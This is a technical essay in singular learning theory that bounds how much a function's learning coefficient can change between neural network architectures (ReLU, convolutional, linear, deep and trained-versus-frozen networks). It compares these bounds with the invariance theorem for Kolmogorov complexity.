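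Two conditions are needed. First, the outputs of $B$ must differ from $f(x;u)$ by at most $M(x)|v|$, where $M(x)^2$ has a finite average $M^2$ over the inputs. Second, for small $v$, the prior density of $B$ must be at least some positive constant times the prior density of $A$ at $u$.

With normal noise of variance 1, the error is half a mean squared difference, and $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, so

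$$K_B(u,v,z) \le 2K_A(u) + M^2|v|^2 .$$

So if $K_A(u) \le \varepsilon/4$ and $|v| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}/M$, then $K_B \le \varepsilon$. The allowed values of $v$ fill an $r$-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{r/2}$, and $z$ can be anywhere in its range. Multiplying the volumes gives

$$V_B(\varepsilon) \ge C\,\varepsilon^{r/2}\,V_A(\varepsilon/4)$$

for all small $\varepsilon$, with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the true function. Comparing exponents, we get

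$$\lambda_B(f) \le \lambda_A(f) + \frac r2 .$$

The added term $r/2$ is half the number of extra parameters that must have particular values for the larger network to emulate the smaller one. Inert parameters add nothing to it.

This bound also follows from general rules for thresholds, which *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) collects and partly extends. A smaller error function has a smaller or equal coefficient, so $\lambda_B$ is at most the coefficient of $K_A(u) + |v|^2$. By the sum rule, this is $\lambda_A$ plus $1/2$ for each entry of $v$. If $\lambda_B$ equals the bound, the rules also imply that the multiplicity $m_B$ is at least $m_A$. Lin's versions assume analytic functions, but the volume argument doesn't need that assumption and also works for networks with kinks in their activation functions.

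Often we can identify the constrained parameters only after changing coordinates. Suppose $A$ uses one weight in two places and $B$ has a separate weight for each. Then $v$ is the difference between the two weights, and $r = 1$. The change need not be smooth. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, proves that thresholds stay the same under any change of coordinates that stretches and shrinks distances by bounded factors.

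Weight sharing can make the gap between the two learning coefficients very large. Take a linear layer that maps 100 numbers to 100 numbers by sliding one filter of three weights along the input. A fully connected linear layer with 10,000 weights can compute the same functions, but only when 9,997 combinations of its weights have particular values. If the inputs vary in every direction, both models are regular, so every function they share (away from the edges of the parameter region) has $\lambda = 3/2$ in the first and $5{,}000$ in the second. The difference equals the bound, $9{,}997/2$, so the bound can't be improved in general.

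The bound can be far from tight. For example, if an extra parameter affects the output only through its square, the error near zero grows like $v^4$, and the parameter adds $1/4$ to the learning coefficient instead of $1/2$.

### What the interpreter costs

Taking logarithms in the volume inequality makes the comparison with Kolmogorov's theorem easier:

$$-\log V_B(\varepsilon) \le -\log V_A(\varepsilon/4) + \frac r2\log\frac1\varepsilon + \log\frac1C .$$

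Kolmogorov's proof starts from a shortest program for $x$ on $V$, while here we start from all the settings of $A$ that come close to $f$. The prefix that encodes $V$ corresponds to the parameter values that make $B$ behave like $A$. The prefix's length, $2|e|+1$ bits, is the same for every string, and $\log(1/C)$ is the same for every function. The term $\frac r2\log\frac1\varepsilon$ has no counterpart in Kolmogorov's proof. It arises because each constrained parameter must be within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its assigned value.

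With $n$ examples, the relevant tolerance is about $1/n$, so each constrained parameter can add up to $\frac12\log n$ to the free energy. For $r = 20$, the total is at most about 138 nats (199 bits) at $n = 10^6$ and 207 nats (299 bits) at $n = 10^9$. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. With a thousand times more data, each of the twenty parameters must be fixed about 32 times more precisely, which takes five more bits per parameter. Averaged over a million examples, 138 nats is only about 0.00014 nats per example.

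If $r = 0$, the growing term disappears, and $B$ needs at most a constant number of bits more than $A$ at every tolerance and for every function, apart from the harmless change from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/4$. This is as close to the one-sided form of Kolmogorov's theorem as one could hope for. Some ReLU networks achieve this constant bound.

### No bound in the other direction

When $B$ contains $A$ and has more parameters, its learning coefficients are often at least as high as $A$'s. For example, if the error in $A$ is $x^2$ and the extra parameter $y$ makes it $x^2 + y^2$, then $\lambda$ rises from $1/2$ to $1$. But an extra parameter can also lower $\lambda$.

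Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's mean is $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - t$. We can think of this as a network with a constant input, three hidden units that square their weights, and an output bias of $-t$. In architecture $A$, $t$ is fixed at zero, so the error is $\frac12(a^2+b^2+c^2)^2 = \frac12 r^4$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. The settings with error below $\varepsilon$ fill a ball whose radius is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so their volume scales as $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ and $\lambda_A = 3/4$. In architecture $B$, $t$ is free. Replacing it by $t' = t - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$ turns the error into $\frac12 t'^2$, so $\lambda_B = 1/2$.

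$A$ computes the zero mean only when all three weights are zero, but the extra parameter in $B$ lets the weights take any values within a range, as long as $t$ cancels them. The difference in volume is already large at moderate precision. With uniform priors on $[-1,1]$, the probability that a random setting of $A$ has a mean within $10^{-4}$ of zero is about $5\times10^{-7}$, and for $B$ it is a hundred times higher.

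With $k$ squares instead of three, $\lambda_A$ is $k/4$ and $\lambda_B$ is still $1/2$. For $k = 100$, $\lambda_A$ is 25, although the architectures differ by only one parameter. Therefore $\lambda_A - \lambda_B$ has no upper bound that depends only on the number of extra parameters.

This is peculiar to the real numbers. Algebraic geometers mostly study the complex log canonical threshold, for which the variables take complex values. Restricting a function to a smooth hypersurface, such as $t = 0$, can only lower the complex threshold near that hypersurface or leave it unchanged. *A short course on geometric motivic integration* sums this up by saying that singularities cannot get better under restriction. If the real threshold followed the same rule, freeing a parameter could never lower $\lambda$ near the copy of $A$ inside $B$.

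Jaudon gives a counterexample over the reals. The function $x^2+y^2+z^2+w^3$ has real threshold $1$ at the origin, but restricting it to $w = 0$ raises the threshold to $3/2$. If the function is the mean of a normal model, the error is proportional to its square, and squaring halves a threshold. The coefficients are therefore $1/2$ and $3/4$, as in the example with $t$. *On real log canonical thresholds* (Saito, 2007) had already shown that the real threshold can exceed the complex one, and can even be greater than 1, which the threshold of a single complex function cannot be. Saito's formula for isolated zeros gives a real threshold of $n/d$ when the lowest-degree part of a function of $n$ variables has degree $d$ and vanishes only at the origin. For $(a^2+b^2+c^2)^2$ this is $3/4$, which confirms the value of $\lambda_A$.

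The difference arises because one more equation can remove much more of a real solution set than of a complex one. The perfect settings of $B$ satisfy $t = a^2+b^2+c^2$ and form a three-dimensional surface. Adding the equation $t = 0$ leaves a single real point. Over the complex numbers, it leaves a two-dimensional surface because squares can cancel. One more polynomial equation over the complex numbers never lowers the dimension at a solution by more than one.

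To turn this into a statement about thresholds, Jaudon counts approximate solutions called $n$-jets. An $n$-jet is a path, given by polynomials in one variable of degree at most $n$, that satisfies the equation up to degree $n$. The larger the dimension of the space of $n$-jets, the lower the threshold. For $x^2+y^2+z^2 = 0$, this dimension is at most $2(n+1)$ over the complex numbers and at most $\frac32(n+1)$ over the reals. Dividing these bounds by $n+1$ and subtracting the results from 3, the number of variables, gives a complex threshold of $1$ and a real one of $3/2$.

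*Semi-continuity of complex singularity exponents and Kähler-Einstein metrics on Fano orbifolds* proves the complex rule differently, using a theorem of Takeo Ohsawa and Kensho Takegoshi that extends complex-analytic functions from a hypersurface to the space around it while bounding an integral. No real version of this theorem can be strong enough to imply the rule, because the rule is false over the reals.

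The complex theory still gives a partial converse. Write the condition that the network matches the truth as a system of equations in the parameters, for instance that each coefficient of a polynomial has the right value. Lin shows that the real threshold of this system is $2\lambda$. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be its complex thresholds in the two architectures at a perfect setting $w$ in the copy of $A$. By the restriction rule, $\ell_A \le \ell_B$. Jaudon also proves that a real threshold is never below the complex one, so $\ell_B \le 2\lambda_B(w)$. Therefore

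$$\tfrac12\,\ell_A \le \lambda_B(w) \le \lambda_A(w) + \frac r2 ,$$

where $\lambda_A(w)$ and $\lambda_B(w)$ are local learning coefficients. If the real and complex thresholds of $A$ agree at $w$, the left side is $\lambda_A(w)$, and the two local coefficients differ by at most $r/2$. They agree whenever $A$ is regular. Lin warns that they are often different in general, and that much less is known about the real ones.

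Even when the local coefficients agree, they agree only at settings in the copy. Elsewhere, $B$ may have settings that compute the same function with a lower coefficient. For example, the network $b\,a^2x^2$ contains the regular model $bx^2$, with $a$ held at 1. At the zero function, both have local coefficient $1/2$ in the copy, but the larger network's overall coefficient is $1/4$, which it attains at settings with $a = 0$.

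### Switched-off ReLU units

Making a network larger usually adds many parameters, and if most of them had to have particular values, the upper bound would soon be too large to be useful. Each extra tanh neuron with one output weight can raise the bound by up to $1/2$, so a thousand of them could raise it by 500. ReLU units often raise it by less. A ReLU unit computes the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

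Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, consider a true function computed by a ReLU network with $N^*$ layers of widths $H_1^*, \dots, H_{N^*}^*$, counting the input as layer 1. The outputs have normal noise of variance 1. The learner is a fully connected ReLU network with $N \ge N^*$ layers of widths $H_1, \dots, H_N$. Its input and output have the same widths as those of the true network. Each of its hidden layers up to layer $N^*-1$ is at least as wide as the corresponding true layer, and each later hidden layer is at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded, or never negative, the average free energy is at most $nS + \lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n$ plus a constant, where $S$ is the entropy of the noise and

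$$\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = \frac12\sum_{k=2}^{N^*} H_k^*\,(H_{k-1}^*+1) .$$

This is half the number of parameters in the true network and does not depend on the size of the learner. For other inputs, the bound has an additional term, $\frac12H_3^*(H_2-H_2^*)$, which grows with the width of the learner's first hidden layer but not with its depth or other widths.

Suppose the true network has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 units each and one output, for a total of 91 parameters. The learner has five hidden layers of 100 units each and 41,601 parameters. The general upper bound of $d/2$ on the learning coefficient is 20,800.5, but the theorem lowers it to 45.5 for bounded inputs and 283 for unbounded inputs.

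The proof finds a set of parameter settings that are good enough and computes its volume. In these settings, part of the learner copies the true network, with parameters within about $1/\sqrt n$ of their true values, and the spare units are switched off. Beyond the first hidden layer, all the inputs to a unit are outputs of other ReLU units, so they can't be negative. If the unit's weights and bias are all negative, the sum is negative for every input to the network, and the unit outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights keep the sum negative, and its outgoing weights multiply zero, so adjusting any of these weights slightly doesn't change the network's output.

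The first hidden layer's inputs are the data, which may have either sign. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a spare unit off. If they are unbounded, no bias is negative enough to keep it off for every input, so the proof instead uses weights close to zero from the spare units to the next layer's working units. There are $H_3^*(H_2-H_2^*)$ of these weights, and each adds $1/2$ to the bound.

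Extra layers must pass the signal on. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a layer with positive weights and biases acts as a linear map on the nonnegative outputs of the previous layer. Nagayasu and Watanabe allow this map to be any matrix in a small range near the identity, and the output layer undoes the combined effect of the extra layers by multiplying by the inverse. Once we measure the output layer's weights relative to that inverse, the weights of the extra layers are inert as well.

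The same construction proves slightly more than the theorem states. With bounded inputs, we can let the parameters $u$ of the embedded network vary freely instead of keeping them close to one true setting. The error in the learner is then exactly the error of the small network at $u$, so $r = 0$ and $V_B(\varepsilon) \ge C\,V_A(\varepsilon)$, provided the copies lie inside the learner's parameter region. It follows that $\lambda_B \le \lambda_A$, which is stronger than $\lambda_B \le d_A/2$ when the small network is itself singular. (ReLU is not an analytic function, so Watanabe's general theorem doesn't guarantee that the exponents exist. This is why Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the free energy directly.)

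Inert parameters still add to the bound on bits. In the example, each of the learner's last four hidden layers has 95 spare units, and each spare unit has a bias and five weights from working units. If all 570 of these numbers in a layer are negative, the spare units are switched off, and under a prior that is symmetric about zero this has probability $2^{-570}$. Over four layers this comes to 2,280 bits, whereas $45.5\log_2 n$ is only about 907 bits for a million examples. There are other ways to switch units off, so the true number of bits is lower, but the constant $C$ can clearly shrink quickly as the learner grows. The bound on bits therefore isn't uniform in the size of the learner, as the bound on $\lambda$ is.

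### Containment in both directions

When inputs are bounded, enlarging a ReLU network within the stated width conditions never raises the learning coefficient of a function it could already compute. So the coefficient of a fixed function approaches a limit over a sequence of such enlargements.

This suggests a way around the missing lower bound. Suppose that $A_k$ sits inside some $B_{k'}$, and $B_{k'}$ sits inside some larger $A_{k''}$. The upper bound, applied twice, compares $A_{k''}$ with $B_{k'}$ and $B_{k'}$ with $A_k$, but it never gives a lower bound for $B_{k'}$ in terms of $A_k$ itself. The difficulty goes away if we let each family use whatever size suits the function best. Let $\lambda_A^*(f)$ be the greatest lower bound of $\lambda_{A_k}(f)$ over all sizes $k$, and define $\lambda_B^*(f)$ in the same way. If every member of each family sits inside some member of the other with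 at most $r$ constrained parameters, then

$$|\lambda_A^*(f) - \lambda_B^*(f)| \le \frac r2$$

for every function $f$ that the families realise. To prove it, note that $\lambda_B^*(f) \le \lambda_{B_{k'}}(f) \le \lambda_{A_k}(f) + r/2$ for every $k$ at which $A_k$ realises $f$, take the greatest lower bound over $k$, and then exchange the families.

This has the two-sided form of Kolmogorov's theorem, and for a similar reason, since Kolmogorov complexity is also a minimum over programs of every length. The hypothesis is difficult to satisfy because one number $r$ has to work for every network size, and $r$ grows with the network if the translation adds constrained weights for each neuron. As with the bound for one fixed pair of architectures, we learn little from the theorem unless $\lambda_A^*$ takes arbitrarily large values.

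### Extra convolutional layers

In some designs, extra layers can raise the learning coefficient. *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) extends the method to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. The networks use ReLU units and filters of 3 by 3 pixels. They average each filter's output over the image and pass the averages to fully connected layers that classify the image. The inputs are bounded, and a smaller network of the same kind generates the labels.

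Without skip connections, the bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in the true network plus

$$\frac12\,(9H+1)\,H$$

for each extra convolutional layer, where $H$ is the number of filters in the true network's last convolutional layer. Extra filters are still free, because negative weights and biases switch them off. An extra layer, however, has to pass the image on unchanged. The proof therefore holds the central weights of its filters at the identity and the other weights at zero. In a fully connected network, a later layer can undo any invertible mixing, but a 3 by 3 filter generally can't undo the blurring of another.

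We can tighten this bound slightly. The central weights only mix the channels at each pixel, and the first fully connected layer can undo this mixing after the averaging. So we need to constrain only the $8H^2$ weights away from the centre, which lowers the bound to $4H^2$ per extra layer. The bound still grows in proportion to the number of extra layers.

A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. With skip connections, the bound is half the number of parameters in the true network, whatever the learner's depth, because an extra block can switch off its filters while the skip connection carries the image past them. The published proof needs a small repair. It makes every bias in the extra layers negative, including the one where the image rejoins, which would subtract a constant from the image. A positive bias there works, since the first fully connected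 layer can remove the constant it adds. The block must also contain at least two layers, so that the last convolution acts on zeros and not on the image.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the bounds on artificial 4-by-4-pixel images in two classes. The true network had one layer of two filters, and the learners had one, two or three layers of four filters. They sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They then averaged the test error over ten runs and multiplied it by the number of examples. In theory this product should approach $\lambda$.

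| Learner | Measured value (standard error) | Upper bound on $\lambda$ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| Two layers, no skip | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| Three layers, no skip | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| Two layers, with skip | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| Three layers, with skip | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All the values are well below half the parameter count, and with three layers the value is far lower with skip connections than without. Otherwise, the experiment is weak evidence. Three of the five values exceed the theoretical upper bound, one by more than three standard errors, and without skip connections the value falls at two layers before it rises at three. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute that dip to the sampler, which needs long runs to converge in large networks. The tested networks also had a skip connection around each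 individual layer, so each extra convolution acted on the image itself, and the argument for a bound of 13 doesn't apply to them.

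## How far apart can two architectures place the same function?

Containment gives an upper bound on the larger network's learning coefficient but no general lower bound. The examples so far compared networks with different numbers of parameters, but large gaps also occur between networks that have the same number of parameters and compute exactly the same functions. These gaps rule out a uniform additive bound for architectures in general. Which of two functions has the lower learning coefficient can also depend on the architecture.

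### Raising a weight to a power

The plain network $y = \theta x$ and the power network $y = \theta^k x$, where $k \geq 3$ is odd, both have a uniform prior on $\theta \in [-1,1]$. Both compute exactly the lines through the origin with slopes from $-1$ to $1$, and in each network every line comes from exactly one setting of $\theta$.

With the inputs scaled as before, when the target is the zero function, the setting $\theta$ has error $\theta^2$ in the plain network and $\theta^{2k}$ in the power network. The good settings, those with error at most $\varepsilon$, therefore satisfy $|\theta| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$ in the plain network and $|\theta| \le \varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$ in the power network, so the zero function has $\lambda = 1/2$ in the first and $\lambda = 1/(2k)$ in the second. At every other slope strictly between $-1$ and $1$, $\lambda = 1/2$ in both networks. For $k = 3$ and $\varepsilon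 = 2^{-60}$, picking out the good settings for the zero function takes 30 bits in the plain network and 10 in the power network.

Now use $D$ independent inputs with mean zero and a separate weight for each. The errors add up, and by the sum rule the zero function has

$$\lambda_{\text{plain}} = \frac D2, \qquad \lambda_{\text{power}} = \frac{D}{2k}.$$

The gap is $D\left(\frac12 - \frac1{2k}\right)$, which grows without limit. For $k=3$ and $D = 100$, the coefficients are 50 and about 16.7.

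The gap still grows with $D$ if we pair networks of different sizes. In a power network with $D'$ inputs, a function with $s$ nonzero slopes has $\lambda = \frac s2 + \frac{D'-s}{2k}$. As $s$ goes from 0 to $D$, this rises by $D\left(\frac12-\frac1{2k}\right)$, while the plain network with $D$ inputs gives $D/2$ for all these functions. So for any $D' \ge D$, the two coefficients differ by at least half that rise for some function. At equal sizes, their ratio never exceeds $k$, so a uniform multiplicative bound holds for any fixed power $k$, but it fails if $k$ may grow with the network.

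The containment argument bounds one coefficient by the other in only one direction, because its condition on the prior fails in the opposite direction. No emulation here needs an extra parameter, so $r = 0$ both ways, and the coefficients would be equal if the condition also held both ways. To find the plain network inside the power network, we use the slope $u = \theta^k$ as the coordinate. The uniform prior on $\theta$ then has density $\frac1{2k}|u|^{1/k-1}$ in $u$, which is never below $\frac1{2k}$, so the condition holds and $\lambda_{\text{power}} \le \lambda_{\text{plain}}$. In the opposite direction, the coordinate is $u = \theta^{1/k}$ and the density is $\frac k2|u|^{k-1}$, which is zero at $u = 0$, so no positive constant satisfies the condition there.

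The reason is that the map from $\theta$ to $\theta^k$ is flat at zero, so its inverse is not smooth there.

Graziani takes from Lin a general upper bound on $\lambda$ at such flat spots. If an architecture has $d$ parameters and the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank $\rho$ at a setting, the local coefficient there is at most $(d+\rho)/4$. Roughly, $\rho$ directions contribute $1/2$ each, and the other $d-\rho$ contribute at most $1/4$ each, because a small step in those directions changes the outputs at most in proportion to its square. At the zero function of the power network, $\rho = 0$, so the bound is $D/4$, half the plain network's value.

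Graziani also considers points where the set of functions that a polynomial network can compute crosses itself. If the map from parameters to functions is not flat at any parameter setting that computes the function at the crossing, $\lambda$ has the same value there as at a typical function. The geometry of the set therefore doesn't determine the coefficient, and two architectures that compute the same set of functions can give the same function different coefficients.

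### Reversing the order of two functions

The power trick can also change which function is simpler. Let the parameters $a$ and $b$ each have a uniform prior on $[-2,2]$. One architecture outputs $(a^3, b)$ and the other outputs $(a, b^3)$, with independent noise of variance 1 on each coordinate.

In the architecture $(a^3,b)$, the target $(0,1)$ has error $\frac12\left(a^6 + (b-1)^2\right)$. The two terms contribute $1/6$ and $1/2$, so $\lambda = 2/3$. For the target $(1,0)$, the cube has a nonzero slope at $a = 1$, so both parameters contribute $1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$. In the architecture $(a,b^3)$ the roles are exchanged:

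| Target | $\lambda$ with outputs $(a^3,b)$ | $\lambda$ with outputs $(a,b^3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 2/3 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 2/3 |

At a tolerance of one in a million, a random setting of $(a^3,b)$ is about 280 times as likely to land near $(0,1)$ as near $(1,0)$. For $(a,b^3)$, the odds are exactly reversed. With $D$ separate copies of the pair, the learning coefficients become $2D/3$ and $D$, so even a very large difference in complexity can change sign between architectures.

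Lau and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the learning coefficient disagrees with Kolmogorov complexity. Their model is $w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$ for $w$ between 0 and 1, where $f_1$ is a simple function such as the identity and $f_2$ is a complicated one such as a random lookup table. The coefficient is $1/2$ at $f_1$ but only $1/16$ at $f_2$, because the output hardly changes when $w$ moves away from 0. If we replace $w^8$ by $1-(1-w)^8$, the model computes the same mixtures of the two functions, but the coefficient becomes $1/16$ at $f_1$ and $1/2$ at $f_2$.

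### The width of a linear network

Nobody builds networks that cube their weights, and ordinary designs might behave better. Linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another, are the best place to check because their exact coefficients are known. *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) covers two layers, a model that statisticians call reduced rank regression. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for any depth, and its two-layer case is as follows.

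Let the network have $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $N$ outputs, and let the true map be a matrix of rank $R$. The rank is the number of independent directions in the map's output, and $H$ must be at least $R$ for the map to be realisable. Write $g_1 = M-R$, $g_2 = N-R$ and $g_3 = H-R$ for the spare dimensions. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{R(M+N-R)}2 + \lambda_0 .$$

The first term is half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank $R$. The second term, $\lambda_0$, comes from the spare dimensions. If the largest of the three numbers $g_i$ is at least the sum of the other two, $\lambda_0$ is half the product of those two. Otherwise

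$$\lambda_0 = \frac{2(g_1g_2+g_1g_3+g_2g_3)-g_1^2-g_2^2-g_3^2}{8},$$

plus $1/8$ if $g_1+g_2+g_3$ is odd.

For a map of rank one with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the formula gives these values:

| Hidden width $H$ | $\lambda$ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 200 |

The coefficient reaches 50 when the hidden layer has width 18 and stays there at all larger widths. The upper bound from containment holds but is loose. Going from width 1 to width 5 adds 40 output weights that must be zero, so the bound allows a coefficient as high as 29.5 at width 5.

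With $M$ inputs and $M$ outputs, a map of rank one has learning coefficient $\lambda = (2M-1)/2$ at width 1 and $M^2/2$ at width $2M$. For $M = 100$ these are 99.5 and 5,000. The difference is $(M-1)^2/2$ and the ratio is a little over $M/2$, so neither is bounded as $M$ grows. The number of inputs and outputs is part of the function, so we can't avoid this growth by comparing networks with different $M$.

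The additive bound also fails when both networks can compute every linear map, so the failure does not depend on using a network of width 1, which computes only maps of rank zero or one. A network of width $M$ or more can compute every $M \times M$ map (within the range of its weights). The zero map has $\lambda = 3M^2/8$ at width $M$, plus $1/8$ if $M$ is odd, and $\lambda = M^2/2$ at width $2M$. For $M = 100$, these values are 3,750 and 5,000. The gap grows with $M$, but the ratio never exceeds $4/3$, whatever the map's rank.

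For square maps and any fixed width, the formula for $\lambda$ in these networks depends only on $H+R$ and never falls as the rank rises. So if one map has a smaller $\lambda$ than another in one of these networks, it cannot have a larger $\lambda$ in a different one, whereas the order can reverse between networks with cubed weights.

### Depth

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, a paper from 2024, describes deep linear networks as a useful toy model for deep learning theory. Extra layers of width $M$ add no new functions, since a product of $M \times M$ matrices is again an $M \times M$ matrix, but they do change the coefficients. For $L$ layers with every width equal to $M$, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

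$$\lambda = \frac{M^2}2 - \frac{(L-1)\,g^2 - a(L-a)}{4L},$$

where $g = M-R$ is the number of missing ranks and $a$ is the remainder when $g$ is divided by $L$. For a map of rank one and $M = 10$, this gives 50, 40 and 36.5 at one, two and three layers. From nine layers on it is 32. In general the coefficient stops changing once $L \ge g$, at $\frac{M^2}2 - \frac{g(g-1)}4$.

The amount subtracted is never more than $M^2/4$, so every coefficient lies between $M^2/4$ and $M^2/2$. Full-width linear networks therefore have a multiplicative bound with factor 2, whatever their size or depth. Changing the depth also never reverses the order of two functions, since a higher rank never lowers the coefficient at any depth. The additive bound still fails. For $M = 100$, the zero map has $\lambda = 5{,}000$ with one layer and $2{,}525$ with a hundred. Biases don't change these gaps because, by Aoyagi's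 theorem, giving every layer a bias adds half the number of outputs to each coefficient.

Depth can lower $\lambda$ much further when the layers are nonlinear and share weights. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, studied networks that apply the same symmetric matrix $W$ in every layer and raise each number to the power $p$ between layers. The diagonal entries of $W$ are $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_2^2$, and the other two entries are both $\theta_1^2$, so there are two parameters at every depth. At $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$ the network computes the zero function. With $p=2$, the exact local coefficients for one to five layers are $3/4$, $1/4$, $3/28$, $1/20$ and $3/124$. Every value that their algorithm produced, including those for $p = 3$ and $p = 4$, fits the formula

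$$\lambda = \frac{3(p-1)}{4(p^L-1)} .$$

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report this as a pattern in the results, but a short argument proves it for every depth. Multiplying $W$ by a number $t$ multiplies the output by $t^S$, with $S = 1 + p + \dots + p^{L-1}$. For a symmetric matrix $W$, the output can vanish for every input only if $W$ is zero or, when $p$ is even, a multiple of the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The entries $\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_2^2$ can't be negative, so the only such multiple allowed is zero. The size of the output therefore stays between two constant multiples of the $S$-th power of the size of $W$, and the error stays between two constant multiples of the $S$-th power of the one-layer error. Raising an error to the power $S$ divides its learning coefficient by $S$. The one-layer error behaves like $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2 + \theta_1^4$ near the origin, so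 its coefficient is $\frac12+\frac14 = \frac34$. Dividing this by $S = (p^L-1)/(p-1)$ gives the formula.

The argument also shows that the origin is the only parameter setting that computes the zero function, so these values are its overall coefficients. The ratio between the coefficients for one layer and for $L$ layers is $S$. This ratio is 31 for five layers with squaring, and it has no upper limit. The difference between the coefficients is always less than $3/4$, because there are only two parameters.

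Estimates from sampling would have exaggerated the ratio. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran the usual sampler on the same networks, without changing its settings between them. With squaring, its estimate was about 10% too low for one layer and 75% too low for five, so the estimated ratio was over 100.

### Training the hidden layer

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) makes a comparison closer to practice. It compares two versions of a network with $M$ inputs, $H$ tanh units and $N$ outputs when the true function is zero. In one version, the input weights are drawn at random and frozen, so only the output weights are trained. In the other, both sets of weights are trained.

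With frozen input weights the model is regular and $\lambda = HN/2$. With trained input weights, Watanabe shows that for large $H$ the coefficient is at most about

$$\frac M2\left(\frac{2}{(M-1)!}\right)^{\frac1{M+1}} H^{\frac M{M+1}}\,N^{\frac1{M+1}} .$$

For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the frozen network has $\lambda = 500{,}000$. The trained network has twice as many trainable weights, but its $\lambda$ is at most about 13,737. For one input and one output, Watanabe quotes an exact formula for the trained network's $\lambda$, which reduces to $\sqrt H/2$ when the number of hidden units $H$ is a perfect square. With 10,000 hidden units, $\lambda$ is 50 for the trained network and 5,000 for the frozen one.

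A rough volume count explains the square root. Suppose all $H$ input weights are smaller than $\delta = \varepsilon^{t/2}$, which has probability about $\varepsilon^{Ht/2}$. When tanh is expanded in powers of $x$, the coefficient of $x^{2j-1}$ in the output is of order $\delta^{2j-1}$. Powers with $\delta^{2j-1}$ below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ don't matter, so only about $1/(2t)$ powers constrain the output weights. The probability of meeting all these constraints is about $\varepsilon^{1/(8t)}$. The total exponent is therefore $\frac{Ht}2 + \frac1{8t}$, which has its minimum, $\sqrt H/2$, at $t = 1/(2\sqrt H)$. Small input weights make the hidden units nearly interchangeable, so most combinations of output weights cancel.

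At equal widths, the two versions' coefficients differ by a factor of about $\sqrt H$, so they don't agree even to within a constant factor. Pairing a frozen network of width $H$ with a trained one of width $H^2$ would equalise the coefficients of the zero function, but a useful pairing would also have to work for every other function the networks share.

### Would it help to admit only natural architectures?

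Lau and colleagues concede that their $w^8$ example feels contrived. They suggest that the parameters in realistic networks act more like source code than like tuning constants, and that learning coefficients could be, in some sense, independent of the model across neural networks or some broader "universality class". They propose this as a direction for research and have no theorem.

The additive bound already fails for linear networks, so it does not hold for "natural" architectures if "natural" means the ones people use. The factor of 2 for full-width linear networks shows that a weaker statement might still hold.

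We could instead look for a mathematical criterion that excludes the cubed weights. Forbidding all flat spots would do this, but it would exclude too much. Graziani proves for polynomial networks that if the derivative has its maximal rank $\kappa$ at every setting that computes a function, then $\lambda = \kappa/2$. Without flat spots, all functions would have the same coefficient, so it couldn't distinguish simpler functions from more complex ones. A useful criterion would have to allow flat spots but control where they occur and how flat they are.

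The search for natural universal machines ran into a different difficulty. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts from the observation that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. For example, the rigged machine $U_s$ can emulate $U$ with a single extra bit, but $U$ needs all of $s$ to emulate $U_s$. Müller turned this into a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. If both values of the bit lead to universal machines, the walk moves to either with equal probability. If only one does, the walk follows that one. Each machine's weight would be the long-run fraction of time the walk spends there, and averaging over machines with these weights would give each string a probability that depends on no particular machine.

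Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines. The proof builds a sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, \dots$ in which $M_i$ turns into $M_{i+1}$ on every input of $i$ bits except the one that is all zeros, so the walk takes this step with probability $1-2^{-i}$. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least that chance of moving along the sequence forever without returning.

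Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights. In Müller's example, a chosen string turns every machine in the set into the same universal machine. If the string has $\ell$ bits, that machine has a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$. But the weights depend on the choice of string and machine, and no set is uniquely natural. Relabeling the outputs of all the machines in any set with stable weights by the same computable permutation gives another set with equally good weights. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the additive constants must fail, because this ambiguity in naming outputs would affect all of them. The theorems cover only the random walk, and the argument for the wider conclusion is informal.

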